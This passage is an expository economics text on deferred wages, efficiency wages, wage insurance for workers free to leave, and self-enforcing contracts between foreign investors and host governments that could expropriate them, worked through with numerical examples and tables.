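T = (g/λ − x)/v

years. The employer pays nv + x in total for n − T years of real work. With n = 40 and the other figures as before, each year of real work costs her

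100 × (4,000 + x)/(3,900 + x).

This falls as x rises, until x reaches 100 and the shirking stops. Without a premium, she pays 4,000 for 39 productive years, or 102.56 a year. With the full premium, she pays 4,100 for 40 productive years, or 102.50 a year. The best contract therefore pays the worker g/λ more than he could earn elsewhere, and he never shirks.

Akerlof and Katz explain the premium as a fixed cost. The employee must still have 100 at stake in his last moment at work, whether he has been there for forty years or one. The employer does best to spread that sum over the longest possible career, so she prefers to hire young people. Akerlof and Katz find that the premium is necessary even though they assume that employers are honest. An employer who might dismiss honest workers to avoid paying them would also have trouble attracting anyone.

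In the forty-year example, though, paying the premium saves the employer only 0.06 per productive year, and the calculation assumes that a shirker produces nothing. If he produced as little as 2.5 per cent of a normal worker's output, the employer would do slightly better to let him shirk for the first year and pay no premium. The saving is larger when the temptation is greater. If the fund had to reach 1,000, each productive year would cost about 133 without a premium and 125 with one, and a shirker would have to produce more than 20 per cent of normal output before the employer did better without the premium.

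Akerlof and Katz acknowledge this exception, crediting it to Kevin M. Murphy. They answer that it requires people to work without pay early in their careers, and that many shirkers do active harm. In their 1986 paper, they retell a case from the port of St John's in Newfoundland, where dockers staged an accident with some crates of men's suits. A forklift driver then stacked other cargo to make a space where the thieves could try on the suits, hidden from the superintendent.

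The result also depends on how productivity develops. If new workers produce little even when they work, the employer loses little when they shirk, and may do better to let the fund build up without paying a premium. But if people become productive only by working, early shirking delays all their later productivity gains, and the premium is worth paying again. An employer also needs no premium if she has enough jobs in which shirking is impossible. She can start people in those jobs at market pay and move them to positions of trust once their funds have grown, as a shop might keep a new assistant away from the till.

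If the employer can choose how closely to watch each worker, she should watch new workers most closely. With a premium of 100 in the fund at the start, catching shirkers at a rate of 0.2 a year is just enough to deter shirking. After one year the fund has doubled and a rate of 0.1 is enough, and after nine years 0.02 is enough. Akerlof and Katz find that the employer still pays a premium when she chooses how closely to monitor.

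The fund would be full from the start if the employer could catch a shirker, say nothing, and dismiss him without his wages just before retirement, because an idle hour in the first week would then put his whole career's pay at risk. But a worker who realised he had been found out would leave or go on shirking, and in many places the delay would expose the employer to a claim for unfair dismissal.

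### What follows for wages and unemployment

A job that pays a premium is worth more than its holder could get elsewhere, so more people want such jobs than employers will hire. Someone without one may offer to do the work for less, but the employer turns him down because at lower pay he would have too little to lose and would shirk. Akerlof and Katz use this argument to defend efficiency wages against the bonding objection. They add that workers in Lazear's model would also earn a premium if employers could not charge fees.

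In their model, a dismissed worker immediately finds a job at v in what they call the secondary labour market, so the rationing applies only to good jobs. If there is no secondary market, v can stand for the expected value of a spell of unemployment followed by another job, and people who fail to get a good job are then out of work.

This matters less when employers can easily catch shirkers. Akerlof and Katz calculate the premium for workers who discount the future at 10 per cent a year and are less patient than their employers. The workers could earn 100 a year elsewhere, and shirking is worth 20 a year to them. If an employer catches shirkers at a rate of 0.2 a year, she must pay a wage of 110 throughout and a final payment of 100. The extra 10 a year is interest on the trust fund, as in Becker and Stigler's scheme, except that the employer has supplied the capital. If she has an even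 chance of catching and dismissing a shirker within a month, the wage falls to 100.24 and the final payment to 2.4. Akerlof and Katz suggest that this may explain why closely supervised jobs tend to pay badly and loosely supervised ones well.

The same calculation raises a difficulty for Lazear, because the wage stays at 110 until the day of retirement, when the lump sum arrives. So if employers keep their word and outside pay doesn't change with age, a deposit gives no reason for wages to rise year by year. Akerlof and Katz conclude that Lazear's upward slope must come from rising outside pay, the danger that one side will cheat, or both.

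### The self-employed as a yardstick

Wages rise with experience, but workers also become more skilled, so a wage record alone doesn't show how much of the rise is due to incentives. Lazear and Moore (1984), in *Incentives, Productivity, and Labor Contracts*, tried to separate the effects of skill and incentives by comparing employees with the self-employed. A self-employed plumber has no employer to cheat, so nobody needs to hold back his pay. If his earnings equal what he produces, their growth measures the growth of his productivity. Any additional growth in a comparable employee's pay would then be the result of incentives.

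They used the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, and found that earnings rose more steeply with experience among employees. They concluded that, "under some strong assumptions", most of the slope in employees' earnings comes from the desire to provide incentives and the rest from on-the-job training.

Kawaguchi (2001), in *Human Capital Accumulation of Salaried and Self-Employed Workers*, repeated Lazear and Moore's comparison with data on white American men from 1985 to 1998 and found similar results. He followed the same men over time, which let him control for lasting differences between them. The first year of experience raised an employee's hourly pay by about 12 per cent and a self-employed man's by about 7 per cent. A first year with the same employer added another 3.2 per cent, while a year in the same business added almost nothing. By Lazear and Moore's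 reasoning, about 8 of the 15 percentage points of an employee's early pay growth would then come from incentives.

That subtraction is valid only if both groups learn at the same pace. In Kawaguchi's model they do not, even though nobody shirks and no employer defers pay. Self-employment is riskier but rewards skill more highly, so it attracts people who are already skilled. Skilled people lose more earnings for each hour they spend learning, and in the model they spend a smaller share of their time on it.

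In Kawaguchi's equations, everyone who stays in one kind of job gains the same absolute amount of skill, whatever his starting level. Suppose each worker gives up 5 in current earnings to learn and gains 10 in later earning power. The earnings of someone who starts at 100 rise from 95 to 110, or about 16 per cent. The earnings of someone who starts at 200 rise from 195 to 210, or about 8 per cent. If the first becomes an employee and the second works for himself, the gap between their growth rates resembles the one in the data, but incentives don't cause it. Two people who start with equal skill would have the same earnings growth in either kind of work.

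Errors in reported income are a less serious problem for Lazear and Moore. Kawaguchi cites an estimate that the self-employed understate their income by 18 per cent on average, but if each person understates it by a constant share, the growth rate is unaffected. New business owners may also deduct their investments from reported earnings and count the returns later, which makes their earnings appear to grow faster than they do. Correcting for this would widen the gap that Lazear and Moore found.

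Another difficulty is that the self-employed may accept lower earnings for independence. Hamilton, in *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, also found in survey data that their earnings grew more slowly, and attributed their staying in business to benefits other than money.

The gap depends on whose income the data include. *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship* (Bhandari, Kass and colleagues, 2024) uses American tax records for 2000 to 2015, which cover high incomes that surveys cut off or miss. People who had tried self-employment earned about the same at 25 as similar people who had stayed in paid jobs. By 55 they earned an estimated average of 134,000 dollars a year, against 79,000 for those who had stayed. Lazear and Moore's subtraction, applied to these averages, would give incentives a negative share of wage growth. But a minority of very successful owners raises the averages considerably. Among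 people who were mainly self-employed, about 57 per cent earned less than comparable employees, and that 57 per cent received only 16 per cent of the total income. The tax records are weak evidence about the typical plumber, but they show how much the result depends on which incomes are compared.

A steeper wage profile among employees would not be enough to identify Lazear's mechanism. In the three-year job, wages rise only once, from 70 to 100, and the worker recovers his deposit through a pension that wage records would omit. Pay can also outgrow productivity for reasons unrelated to shirking. In Harris and Holmström's model, for example, the employer pays a new worker less than he is expected to produce because she is also selling him insurance.

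## Harris and Holmström: rising wages as insurance for a worker who may leave

Harris and Holmström (1982), in *A Theory of Wage Dynamics*, derive a wage profile like Lazear's without assuming that workers might cheat. In their model, output depends only on the worker's ability and on luck, and the worker and employer observe it equally well.

### A worker whose ability nobody knows

When a graduate takes his first job, neither he nor his employer knows how good he will be at it. In period t he produces

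yₜ = η + εₜ,

where η is his ability, which never changes, and εₜ is luck. Both sides start with the same estimate of η and revise it as they see his results. In Mukoyama's version of the model, the estimate mₜ changes according to

mₜ₊₁ = (hₜmₜ + yₜ)/(hₜ + 1),

where hₜ measures the precision of the estimate and grows by 1 each period. For example, if the estimate is 10 and its precision is 1, an output of 14 raises it to 12. At a precision of 9, the same output raises it only to 10.4. A bad year therefore matters much more to a beginner's reputation than to a veteran's.

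The worker is risk-averse, so losing 5 hurts him more than gaining 5 pleases him. Employers are risk-neutral and compete for workers until they expect no profit. An employer must honour her contract to the end, but the worker may leave whenever he likes, and other employers know his record as well as his current one does. He cannot borrow or save, though Mukoyama points out that the ban on saving makes no difference, since he would not want to save under the best contract.

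### Two years of work

Suppose the worker's expected output is 10 in the first year. By the second year, everyone knows whether he produces 15 or 5, which are equally likely at the start. There is no discounting. If his wage always equalled his expected output, he would earn 10 and then either 15 or 5, and he would be willing to give up some money to avoid the risk of earning only 5.

The employer can promise him more than 5 after bad news, but she has to pay for the promise somehow. She cannot take the money from workers who turn out well, because another employer would offer them 15. It has to come out of the first year's pay, before anyone knows which workers will need it. Let w be the first wage, and suppose she promises to go on paying w after bad news. She breaks even if

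w + ½ × 15 + ½ × w = 10 + 10,

which gives w = 12.5/1.5 = 8.33. The worker earns 8.33 in the first year, followed by 15 or 8.33.

The 1.67 withheld from his first wage is an insurance premium. After bad news, the employer pays 8.33 for an output of 5 and loses 3.33. This happens half the time, so the insurance costs her 1.67 on average, which equals the premium.

The employer could also break even with other contracts, such as one that pays 9 in the first year and 7 after bad news. Bad news comes only half the time, so she would still break even if she cut the first wage by 0.1 and raised the wage after bad news by 0.2. The worker would gain from this change because extra money is worth more to him when he earns 7 than when he earns 9. Further changes of this kind would keep helping him until the two wages were equal.

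The insurance is incomplete because the worker's pay still depends on the news. Suppose his satisfaction grows with the logarithm of his pay, so that a 10 per cent raise always pleases him equally. The contract then gives him about half the benefit of a guaranteed income of 10 in both years.

Thomas and Worrall (2007), in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market*, explain that a worker who is free to leave for an equally well-insured job can still be insured because he pays the premium before he can claim. If the news is then bad, he has every reason to stay, and if it is good, he owes the employer nothing.

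### Why the wage never falls

The same kind of exchange determines the wage over a longer career. It can improve any contract that lets the wage fall from one year to the next in some circumstances. The employer could trim the earlier, higher wage and add to the later, lower one without raising her expected costs. The worker would prefer the smoother pay, and he would have more reason to stay because more of his pay would lie ahead.

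A rising wage is also uneven, and the worker would like to take some of the later money early. But if the employer lowered the later wage, he might leave before he had worked for it. So the wage rises only when he would otherwise leave, and by just enough to keep him. Mukoyama derives both halves of the result from one equation:

u′(wₜ₋₁) − u′(wₜ) = μₜ/δᵗ⁻¹.

u′(w) is the satisfaction the worker gets from one more unit of pay at wage w, and μₜ measures how much the need to keep him from leaving in period t worsens the contract. Because μₜ is never negative, u′(w) never rises, so the wage never falls. If he would stay anyway, μₜ is zero and the wage doesn't change.

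The employer has to match an outside offer that is lower than the worker's perceived productivity, because a new employer would also charge him for insurance. Hartog and Raposo (2015), in *Are Starting Wages Reduced by an Insurance Premium for Preventing Wage Decline?*, quote Harris and Holmström's description of this market wage as perceived productivity minus an insurance premium. The premium depends only on the worker's age and the precision of beliefs about his productivity, and it shrinks as either increases.

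A three-year career is long enough to show this. In this example, the estimate starts at 10 and rises or falls by 4 after the first year and by 2 after the second, with equal chances each time.

| Year | Estimated output | Outside offer | Premium in that offer | Wage of a worker hired in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 2, after good news | 14 | 13.33 | 0.67 | 13.33 |
| 2, after bad news | 6 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 8 |
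| 3, good then good | 16 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 3, good then bad | 12 | 12 | 0 | 13.33 |
| 3, bad then good | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3, bad then bad | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The premium falls in the second year partly because there is only one more year to insure and partly because there is less left to learn. If the estimate could still move by 4, the premium would be 1.33 instead of 0.67. Good news does not always bring a raise. The worker whose estimate recovers from 6 to 8 gets none, since he was already earning 8.

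On average, workers in this example earn 8 in the first year, 10.67 in the second and 11.33 in the third, while their average output stays at 10. Harris and Holmström suggest this explains why earnings may rise with experience even after controlling for productivity.

Harris and Holmström's model also weakens Lazear and Moore's comparison of employees with the self-employed. A self-employed worker with the same prospects has no employer to insure him, so his average earnings would stay at 10. Lazear and Moore would attribute the employees' steeper earnings profile to incentives, although nobody in the model can shirk.

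### Tying the worker down, or lending him money

If the worker could commit to staying for both years of the first example, the employer would pay him 10 throughout. She would make 5 on him after good news and lose 5 after bad news. He would be fully insured, and his wage would not rise.

Letting the worker borrow affects his pay differently. In the table, he can borrow up to a limit without interest and must repay in the second year whether or not he changes jobs.

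| The worker's situation | First wage | Wage after good news | Wage after bad news | What he spends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to leave, no borrowing | 8.33 | 15 | 8.33 | 8.33, then 15 or 8.33 |
| Free to leave, can borrow 2 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 9, then 13 or 9 |
| Free to leave, can borrow 5 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 10, then 10 |
| Bound to stay | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10, then 10 |

With a loan of 5, he can afford to work for 5 in the first year. The employer uses the 5 she withheld to pay him 15 in the second year whatever the news, so he never gains by leaving. He repays the loan and has 10 to spend in each year, just as he would if he could commit to staying. Thomas and Worrall show that an up-front payment has the same effect. If the employer can commit, a worker can get full insurance by paying her a large enough bond that he forfeits if he quits. They add that the law may restrict such payments.

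In this model, the employer therefore backloads pay because the worker cannot commit to staying, not because he lacks money. The worker's inability to borrow limits how much of his pay the employer can postpone.

The intermediate case, in which the worker can borrow 2, may be the most realistic. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1986), in *Insurance and Labor Market Contracting*, argue that workers can often borrow something, but less than they would like, because of flaws in the capital market. In their two-period model, as Thomas and Worrall describe it, the wage rises in the second period whether or not the worker turns out to be productive. The second row of the table has the same pattern, with the wage rising from 7 to 15 or 11.

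### When the employer may leave too

In Harris and Holmström's model, the employer would like to break her promise after bad news. She is paying 8.33 for an output of 5, and in the last year of the contract she has no future gains to protect. If she could dismiss the worker, he would foresee being dismissed and refuse the low first wage, so the insurance would disappear.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, study how much insurance is possible when either side can walk away. In their model, the spot wage, which is the going rate for one period's work with no promise about the next, varies, but there is no learning about ability. A risk-neutral employer and a risk-averse worker, who can neither save nor borrow, can agree on a steadier wage, but no court enforces the agreement. The relationship has no fixed end date, and anyone who breaks the agreement has to trade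 at the spot wage from then on.

This punishment requires everyone to know who has broken an agreement and to refuse that person another one. If both sides could start again elsewhere without loss, no insurance would be sustainable. Thomas and Worrall's 2007 survey describes later models in which the risk of unemployment between jobs serves as the penalty instead.

Thomas and Worrall find that each spot wage has its own band of acceptable contract wages. The worker is indifferent between staying and leaving at the bottom of the band, and the employer is indifferent at the top. The contract wage stays the same if last period's wage lies inside the current band, and otherwise moves to the nearest edge. The reasoning is the same as in Harris and Holmström's model, except that raising a later wage to smooth the worker's pay may now make the employer leave. So the wage can fall, but only when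 the employer would otherwise leave.

Suppose the spot wage is 5 or 15 with equal probability in every period, whatever it was before, and the worker's satisfaction again grows with the logarithm of his pay. The bands then depend on how much both sides value the future.

| δ | Band when the spot wage is 5 | Band when the spot wage is 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 to 9.50 | 9.15 to 15 |
| 0.8 | 5 to 7.04 | 11.94 to 15 |
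| 0.7 | 5 only | 15 only |

At δ = 0.9, any wage between 9.15 and 9.50 is acceptable in both good and bad times. A worker hired at 5 in a bad period gets a raise to 9.15 in the first good one and earns that amount from then on. At δ = 0.8, no wage is acceptable in both. Once the spot wage has taken both values, the contract wage switches between 7.04 and 11.94, which is still much steadier than the spot wage's switching between 5 and 15. At δ = 0.7, neither side cares enough about the future to make a sacrifice today, and the worker earns the spot wage.

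The table also shows some general properties of the bands, which Parlatore Siritto (2011) lists in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, a set of lecture slides on the model. A higher spot wage raises both edges of the band, and the spot wage always lies within its own band. The lowest spot wage is the bottom of its band, and the highest is the top of its own.

### What happens to the upward drift

If only the employer is bound, the wage bands have floors but no ceilings. As Thomas and Worrall note in their survey, the wage then rises when it is below the current floor and otherwise stays where it is. Beaudry and DiNardo (1991) apply this idea to the business cycle and predict that a worker's pay depends on the lowest unemployment rate since he joined the firm. If better outside offers raised his pay in a boom, he keeps the raise through the next recession.

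If the employer can also leave, wages again have ceilings and can fall. At δ = 0.9, a worker who starts at 15 in a good period drops to 9.50 in the first bad one and stays there. Pay drifts upward for workers who start near the bottom of the bands and downward for those who start near the top. The starting wage depends on how well the worker can bargain when he is hired. Its effect eventually disappears if the bands don't overlap, because two workers who have reached the same edge earn the same from then on.

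The employer's freedom to leave can also make a raise larger. At δ = 0.8, a worker hired at a wage of 5 in a bad period would get a permanent raise to 9.67 in the first good one if his employer were bound. If she is free to leave, he gets 11.94, because he knows she will cut his wage to 7.04 when times turn bad and so needs more in good times to make staying worthwhile.

### Telling insurance from deterrence

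Harris and Holmström's explanation requires a worker who dislikes risk, whereas Lazear's works even if the worker is indifferent to risk, provided that he has a chance to cheat. An incentive constraint shapes Lazear's contract, while Harris and Holmström's is shaped by a participation constraint, which forces the employer to pay more only when a worker's prospects elsewhere have improved.

The two theories therefore differ on who loses by leaving. In the three-year job from Lazear's theory, every honest worker would lose 30 by being dismissed. In the two-year insurance example, a worker would lose 3.33 by leaving after bad news and nothing by leaving after good news, so the contract ties disappointing workers most closely to the firm.

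The two theories also predict different pay records. Lazear's employer can set the whole wage schedule on the first day, and every worker who doesn't shirk will follow it. Under Harris and Holmström's contract, people hired on the same wage come to earn different wages as their abilities become known, and some never get a raise. Closer supervision reduces the need for deferred pay in Lazear's theory but has no effect on the insurance premium, which depends on how uncertain a recruit's ability is. If second-year output in the two-year example is 10 + s or 10 − s, the first wage is 10 − s/3, so recruits whose ability is harder to judge should start on lower pay.

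Hartog and Raposo tested this last prediction on nearly 90,000 young people who started work in Portugal in 2000. They grouped the workers by education, region and industry, and used the spread of each group's pay in 2006 to measure how uncertain their abilities had been at the start. Portuguese law forbids wage cuts, which should give employers more reason to charge for the risk through lower starting wages. Yet starting wages were higher in the groups whose later pay varied more. Hartog and Raposo suggest that the market was compensating workers for the financial risk of their education.

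The spread of later pay is an imperfect measure of the spread of ability, because a wage that never falls doesn't reflect how unproductive some workers turn out to be. This is unlikely to explain the result, though, since later pay in the two-year example is either 10 + s or 10 − s/3, which still varies more when ability does. The finding is evidence against the premium, at least for these workers, but a worker could still have a wage that never falls if someone else bore the cost.

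Harris and Holmström's contract would do little to prevent theft. A worker whose pay has just risen to 15 could earn 15 elsewhere, so dismissal would cost him nothing. If he also had a chance to steal during the second year, the employer would have to hold back part of the 15 until the end of the year, for instance by paying a wage of 13 and a pension of 2. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts Redux* (2023), Thomas and Worrall connect their own insurance model to informal agreements about costly effort that the employer can observe. In their 1994 model of foreign investment, the government can walk away from the agreement and keep the plant.

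## Thomas and Worrall: paying nothing until the relationship has matured

No court can make a government keep its word to a foreign investor. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 firms to give up their holdings, according to a count cited in Thomas and Worrall's *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (1990). Sanctions from the investor's home country gave little protection. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the petrol distribution facilities of three American companies. With the aid already gone, Sri Lanka had nothing further to lose, and it nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities in the country.

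The host country in Thomas and Worrall's model behaves the same way. It refrains from seizing the company's output only while it has enough to lose by doing so, and the company has to make sure that it does.

### The company's problem

Each year the company invests an amount I. Chance then determines the state s, such as a good or bad year for prices, and the project yields r(I, s). Under the contract, the host keeps tₛ and the company gets the rest. The host can instead seize everything. In the basic version, the capital wears out within the year, so the host can seize only that year's output.

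The host is the agent and the company is the principal. Both are risk-neutral and discount at δ. The company cannot take out more than the project has produced, and the host puts in no money, so tₛ cannot be negative. If the host seizes the output, the company never invests there again, and the host cannot run the project alone.

The relationship has no fixed end. If there were a known last year, the host would seize that year's output, so the company would not invest. The host would then have no reason to hold back in the year before. Lazear's three-year job could end on a set date because the employer had committed to paying a pension, but in this model neither side can commit to anything.

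Let V be the host's promised value at the start of a year, and Vₛ its promised value from the next year on if the state is s. The company chooses I, tₛ and Vₛ to solve

P(V) = max { −I + E[r(I, s) − tₛ + δP(Vₛ)] },

where E denotes the average over the states. Besides tₛ ≥ 0, three constraints limit its choice:

- No seizure: tₛ + δVₛ ≥ r(I, s) in every state. What the host gets by honouring the contract must be worth at least the whole output.
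- The company's participation: P(Vₛ) ≥ 0 in every state. The company can also walk away, so it must never expect a loss from continuing.
- Promise-keeping: E[tₛ + δVₛ] ≥ V. The company must deliver, in cash or in new promises, the value it promised earlier.

With promise-keeping, the problem can be solved one year at a time. The company needs to know only how much it now owes, however long the two sides have dealt with each other.

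### Why a constant deal wastes money

In Thomas and Worrall's numerical example, good and bad years are equally likely. An investment of I yields 4√I in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or 2√I on average. The efficient investment is 1, since anything invested beyond that would return less than it costs. This produces an average surplus of 1 a year, which has a present value of 8 at δ = 7/8.

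Conditions never change in this example, so the company could offer the same terms every year. Suppose it invests 1 each year and pays the host 0.89 after each good year. The host could seize 4. If it keeps to the deal, it gets 0.89 now and a future worth 3.56, or 3.11 after discounting, which also adds up to 4. The company would expect to earn 4.44. It does better with a smaller project, because the host can seize less and so the company can pay it less. The best constant deal is an investment of 0.60 and a payment of 0.69 after each good year, which gives the company an expected 4.84 and the host 2.77.

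Now suppose the company skips the first payment of 0.69 and raises every later one to 0.89. When the first good year comes, the host forgoes 0.69, but the value of its future payments rises by 0.79, which is worth 0.69 today. It therefore has as much reason as before not to seize the output. From the next year on it has more to lose, so the company can safely invest 1 instead of 0.60. The host is as well off as under the constant deal, and the company's expected payoff is now 5.15.

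A payment due in the fifth year deters seizure in all five years, because the host would lose it by seizing the output in any of them, whereas the same payment made in the first year deters seizure only in that year. Postponing it, with interest, therefore leaves the first no-seizure constraint unchanged and relaxes the four that follow. The deferred bonus in the two-period example similarly used one reward to motivate work twice, which let the principal pay less. Here the company can also use the saving to invest more.

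### From the first investment to the efficient one

The contract that is best for the company starts with a smaller investment and postpones payment further, paying nothing until the third good year.

| Good years so far | Host's promised value V | Investment | Output if the year is good | Payment to the host if the year is good | Company's expected profit P(V) | Cost to the company of promising one more unit |
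|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 0.26 | 2.03 | 0 | 5.57 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 0.43 | 2.61 | 0 | 5.43 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2.98 | 0.70 | 3.36 | 0.25 | 4.97 | 0.84 |
| 3 or more | 3.56 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 4.44 | 1 |

The constraints determine these numbers. A bad year leaves nothing to seize, so V stays where it was. In a good year, the company gives the host just enough to prevent a seizure, which is 4√I in cash and promises together. Promise-keeping then requires

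V = ½ × δV + ½ × 4√I,

and so 4√I = (2 − δ)V. While the company pays no cash, all of this value has to come from the future. The promised value after a good year, V′, must therefore satisfy δV′ = (2 − δ)V, or

V′ = V(2 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 7/8 the multiplier is 9/7, so V grows by about 29 per cent in each good year. Investment, I = (2 − δ)²V²/16, grows with it and reaches the efficient level of 1 when V is 4/(2 − δ) = 3.56. In the third good year the rule would raise V from 2.98 to 3.84, more than efficient investment requires. The company raises V only to 3.56 and pays the difference in cash, which comes to 0.25 after discounting.

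Half of all years are good, so the host waits six years on average for its first payment. After that, the timing of payments again matters little, and paying 0.89 after each good year is one of several schedules that would keep investment at 1.

The company chooses the starting value of 1.81 because that maximizes its own profit. It cannot start the host at zero, because a host with no future gains to lose would seize whatever the project produced. Any investment therefore requires the company to leave the host a rent. If the host could commit to honouring the contract, the company would earn the full 8, about 2.4 more than it does. The host receives 1.8 of that difference, and the remaining 0.6 is lost because investment starts too low.

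A host with money could avoid the wait by paying the company 3.56 on the first day, which is what the relationship would be worth to the host from the outset. The company would invest 1 immediately and collect 3.56 + 4.44 = 8, so the outcome would be the first best. This payment is the deposit in Lazear's theory, and a host that cannot pay it builds it up by going unpaid through the early good years. Thomas and Worrall (2018), looking back on this literature in *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information*, note that limited liability restricts how fast a contract can backload rewards.

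### When the future is worth too little

Efficient investment is possible only if both sides are patient enough. The most the company can give away without making a loss is 2 in each good year, since it then keeps 2 half the time and just recovers its investment of 1. That would give the host a promised value of 1/(1 − δ). To protect an output of 4, the contract needs

2 + δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

which holds if δ is at least 2/3.

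Below that threshold, investment still rises but never reaches 1. At δ = 5/8 it starts at 0.10, rises to 0.47 after one good year and to 0.83 after a second, where it stays. From then on, the host receives 1.98 out of 3.64 in every good year and the company only breaks even, so all the company's profit comes before then. The company cannot postpone payments any further, because it would then prefer to leave when they fell due.

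In this example, some investment is possible at any δ above zero because the first small amounts bring very large returns per unit spent. Thomas and Worrall show that if the average return per unit has an upper limit, there is also a lower threshold for δ, below which the company invests nothing.

### Why promised value never falls

The pattern doesn't depend on the square roots or on having only two states. Let −P′(V) be the cost to the company of promising the host one more unit, as in the last column of the table. This cost rises with V. If the company's own participation constraint doesn't bind, the best contract satisfies

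−P′(Vₛ) = −P′(V) + μₛ,

where μₛ measures how much the danger of seizure in state s worsens the contract. Because μₛ is never negative, the cost of a promise never falls, and so V never falls either. It stays the same in states where the host would not be tempted anyway and rises in the others, like a ratchet. Harris and Holmström's wage follows the same logic, with a tempting outside offer in place of a tempting output.

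The last column also shows why the company pays no cash at first. Paying the host a unit of cash always costs the company 1. Early in the relationship, promising the host a unit costs less, because the promise also makes more investment safe. In the first row, an additional promise costs nothing. The company therefore rewards the host only with promises until promising another unit costs 1, or until V reaches the highest level at which the company is still willing to stay.

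Investment follows from the condition

E[r′(I, s)(1 − μₛ)] = 1,

where r′ is the extra output from one more unit invested. Without the danger of seizure, every μₛ would be zero and the company would invest until the average extra output equalled its cost. With it, part of the extra output only adds to what the host could take, so the company stops earlier. In the first row of the table μ is 0.49 in a good year, and the company behaves as if it would lose about half of any additional output.

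The published article, Thomas and Worrall (1994), has the same title and main results as the working paper. Investment starts below the efficient level, rises, and for some parameter values approaches that level.

The model also predicts that investment rises after good years, since the host is more tempted to seize a larger output and the company has to promise it more in return. Once payments to the host become high, they should stay high for several years. Thomas and Worrall mention a study of bauxite mining in Jamaica that found some support for the opposite pattern, with tax revenues moving against the business cycle. Its author argued that governments stay in office by keeping income growth steady. A government with that aim cares when the money arrives, whereas the basic model assumes it does not.

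### A cautious host and a lasting plant

Risk-neutrality is a strong assumption for a poor country with one large project and little access to credit. A risk-averse host suffers from years without income, so paying it nothing is expensive for the company. Thomas and Worrall find that the company may then make some payments from the start. The average payment still never falls over time, though the actual payment may drop in a bad year. V and investment still follow the ratchet. If efficient investment is sustainable, the contract approaches it but never reaches it.

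Their proof requires that the host not be too risk-averse relative to how quickly the returns to investment diminish. This limits what the extension can show about the poorest hosts, who would find a long wait hardest to bear.

Real factories also outlast a single year. A host that seizes one gets the machines as well as the year's output, and if it can't operate them, it can still sell them for scrap. When Thomas and Worrall add lasting capital to the risk-neutral model, the capital stock grows in steps, as investment did before, until it reaches the efficient size or the largest size the contract can protect. The growth is gradual because no court enforces the contract. If one did, the company would build the whole plant on the first day. The model has no extra cost for installing equipment quickly, which is how economists often explain slow growth of this kind.

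### If the two sides can make up

All these contracts rely on the threat that a seizure will end the relationship for good. After a seizure, however, both sides would gain from starting again. The company earns nothing by staying away and could earn 5.57 by returning on the original terms. If the host expects the company to return, the threat is much less of a deterrent.

Thomas and Worrall therefore look for a punishment that the two sides would not want to undo. The harshest one puts the host back at the starting value of V, as if the relationship were new. Any lower value would also be worse for the company, so both would agree to abandon it. With Vmin for this starting value, the no-seizure constraint becomes

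tₛ + δVₛ ≥ r(I, s) + δVmin.

Thomas and Worrall solve a case in which an investment of I yields √I every year. The efficient investment is 0.25, and at δ = 0.9 the total surplus is worth 2.5.

| | A seizure ends the relationship | The two sides start again after a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Host's promised value at the start | 0.32 | 1.61 |
| Company's expected profit at the start | 2.12 | 0.75 |
| First investment | 0.10 | 0.03 |
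| Year in which investment becomes efficient | 6 | 3 |
| Lowest δ at which efficient investment is sustainable | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A second chance is very valuable to the host, because the company must now offer the host much more than a fresh start would. However patient the two sides are, the host gets about two-thirds of the surplus or more, whereas patient parties could share it in almost any proportion if a break were permanent. The total hardly changes, at 2.36 instead of 2.44. Investment starts lower and becomes efficient sooner, but V still rises and the host still receives nothing in the early years. The argument for postponing payment still holds, because the only change to the problem is a constant added to one constraint.

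Asheim and Strand showed that the self-enforcing wage contracts in Thomas and Worrall's 1988 model already survive renegotiation.

### What the host could do by itself

If the host can operate the project after driving the company out, its fallback is worth more than zero. Thomas and Worrall note that this, too, would only add terms to the right-hand side of the no-seizure constraint. They expect the pattern to stay the same as long as the host's technology is less efficient than the company's.

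This is less reassuring because, as Tomz and Wright (2008) point out, a company making a direct investment can't take back everything it brings. Local workers it has trained to operate the project can go on doing so long after it leaves. The host's fallback therefore improves over time, and the company has to raise V just to keep the host's loss from a seizure constant. If the workers learn quickly enough, postponed payments may not raise V fast enough, and the company may prefer a technology that the host cannot run without it. Thomas and Worrall list choosing such a technology among the precautions companies take, along with spreading the parts of an operation over several countries.

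A government that defaults on a loan keeps money that it can save and use to finance later projects. Bulow and Rogoff argued in 1989 that such a government could put the money into contracts it pays for in advance and end up better off than if it had repaid. Thomas and Worrall accept that this criticism would apply to their model if the company supplied only funds, so they restrict the model to investors who also bring technology and expertise that the host cannot buy elsewhere.

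Later economists nevertheless applied the framework to public debt. Aguiar and Amador (2011) study a country whose successive governments can each repudiate its debt and expropriate capital. In their model, a government that does so is punished by losing both foreign credit and investors' trust in the tax system, and the economy falls back to high taxes and low investment.

### The obsolescing bargain

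The economist Charles Kindleberger suggested in 1969 that a host country's bargaining strength might tend to increase over time. Raymond Vernon, another economist, took up the idea in 1971 and called it the "obsolescing bargain". A company is in a strong position before it invests, because the host wants the project. Once the company has sunk its money into a mine, it can't take the mine away, so the host can demand better terms.

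The company's expected profit falls in Thomas and Worrall's model as well, from 5.57 to 4.44 in the example, while output in a good year nearly doubles. But the company has no sunk investment, since its capital lasts only a year, and the host does not become a tougher negotiator. Both sides foresee the shift when they first agree, and the company accepts it because it can invest more safely when the host has more to lose. An observer who saw only the rising payments could easily think the host had forced a renegotiation when the contract was working as planned.

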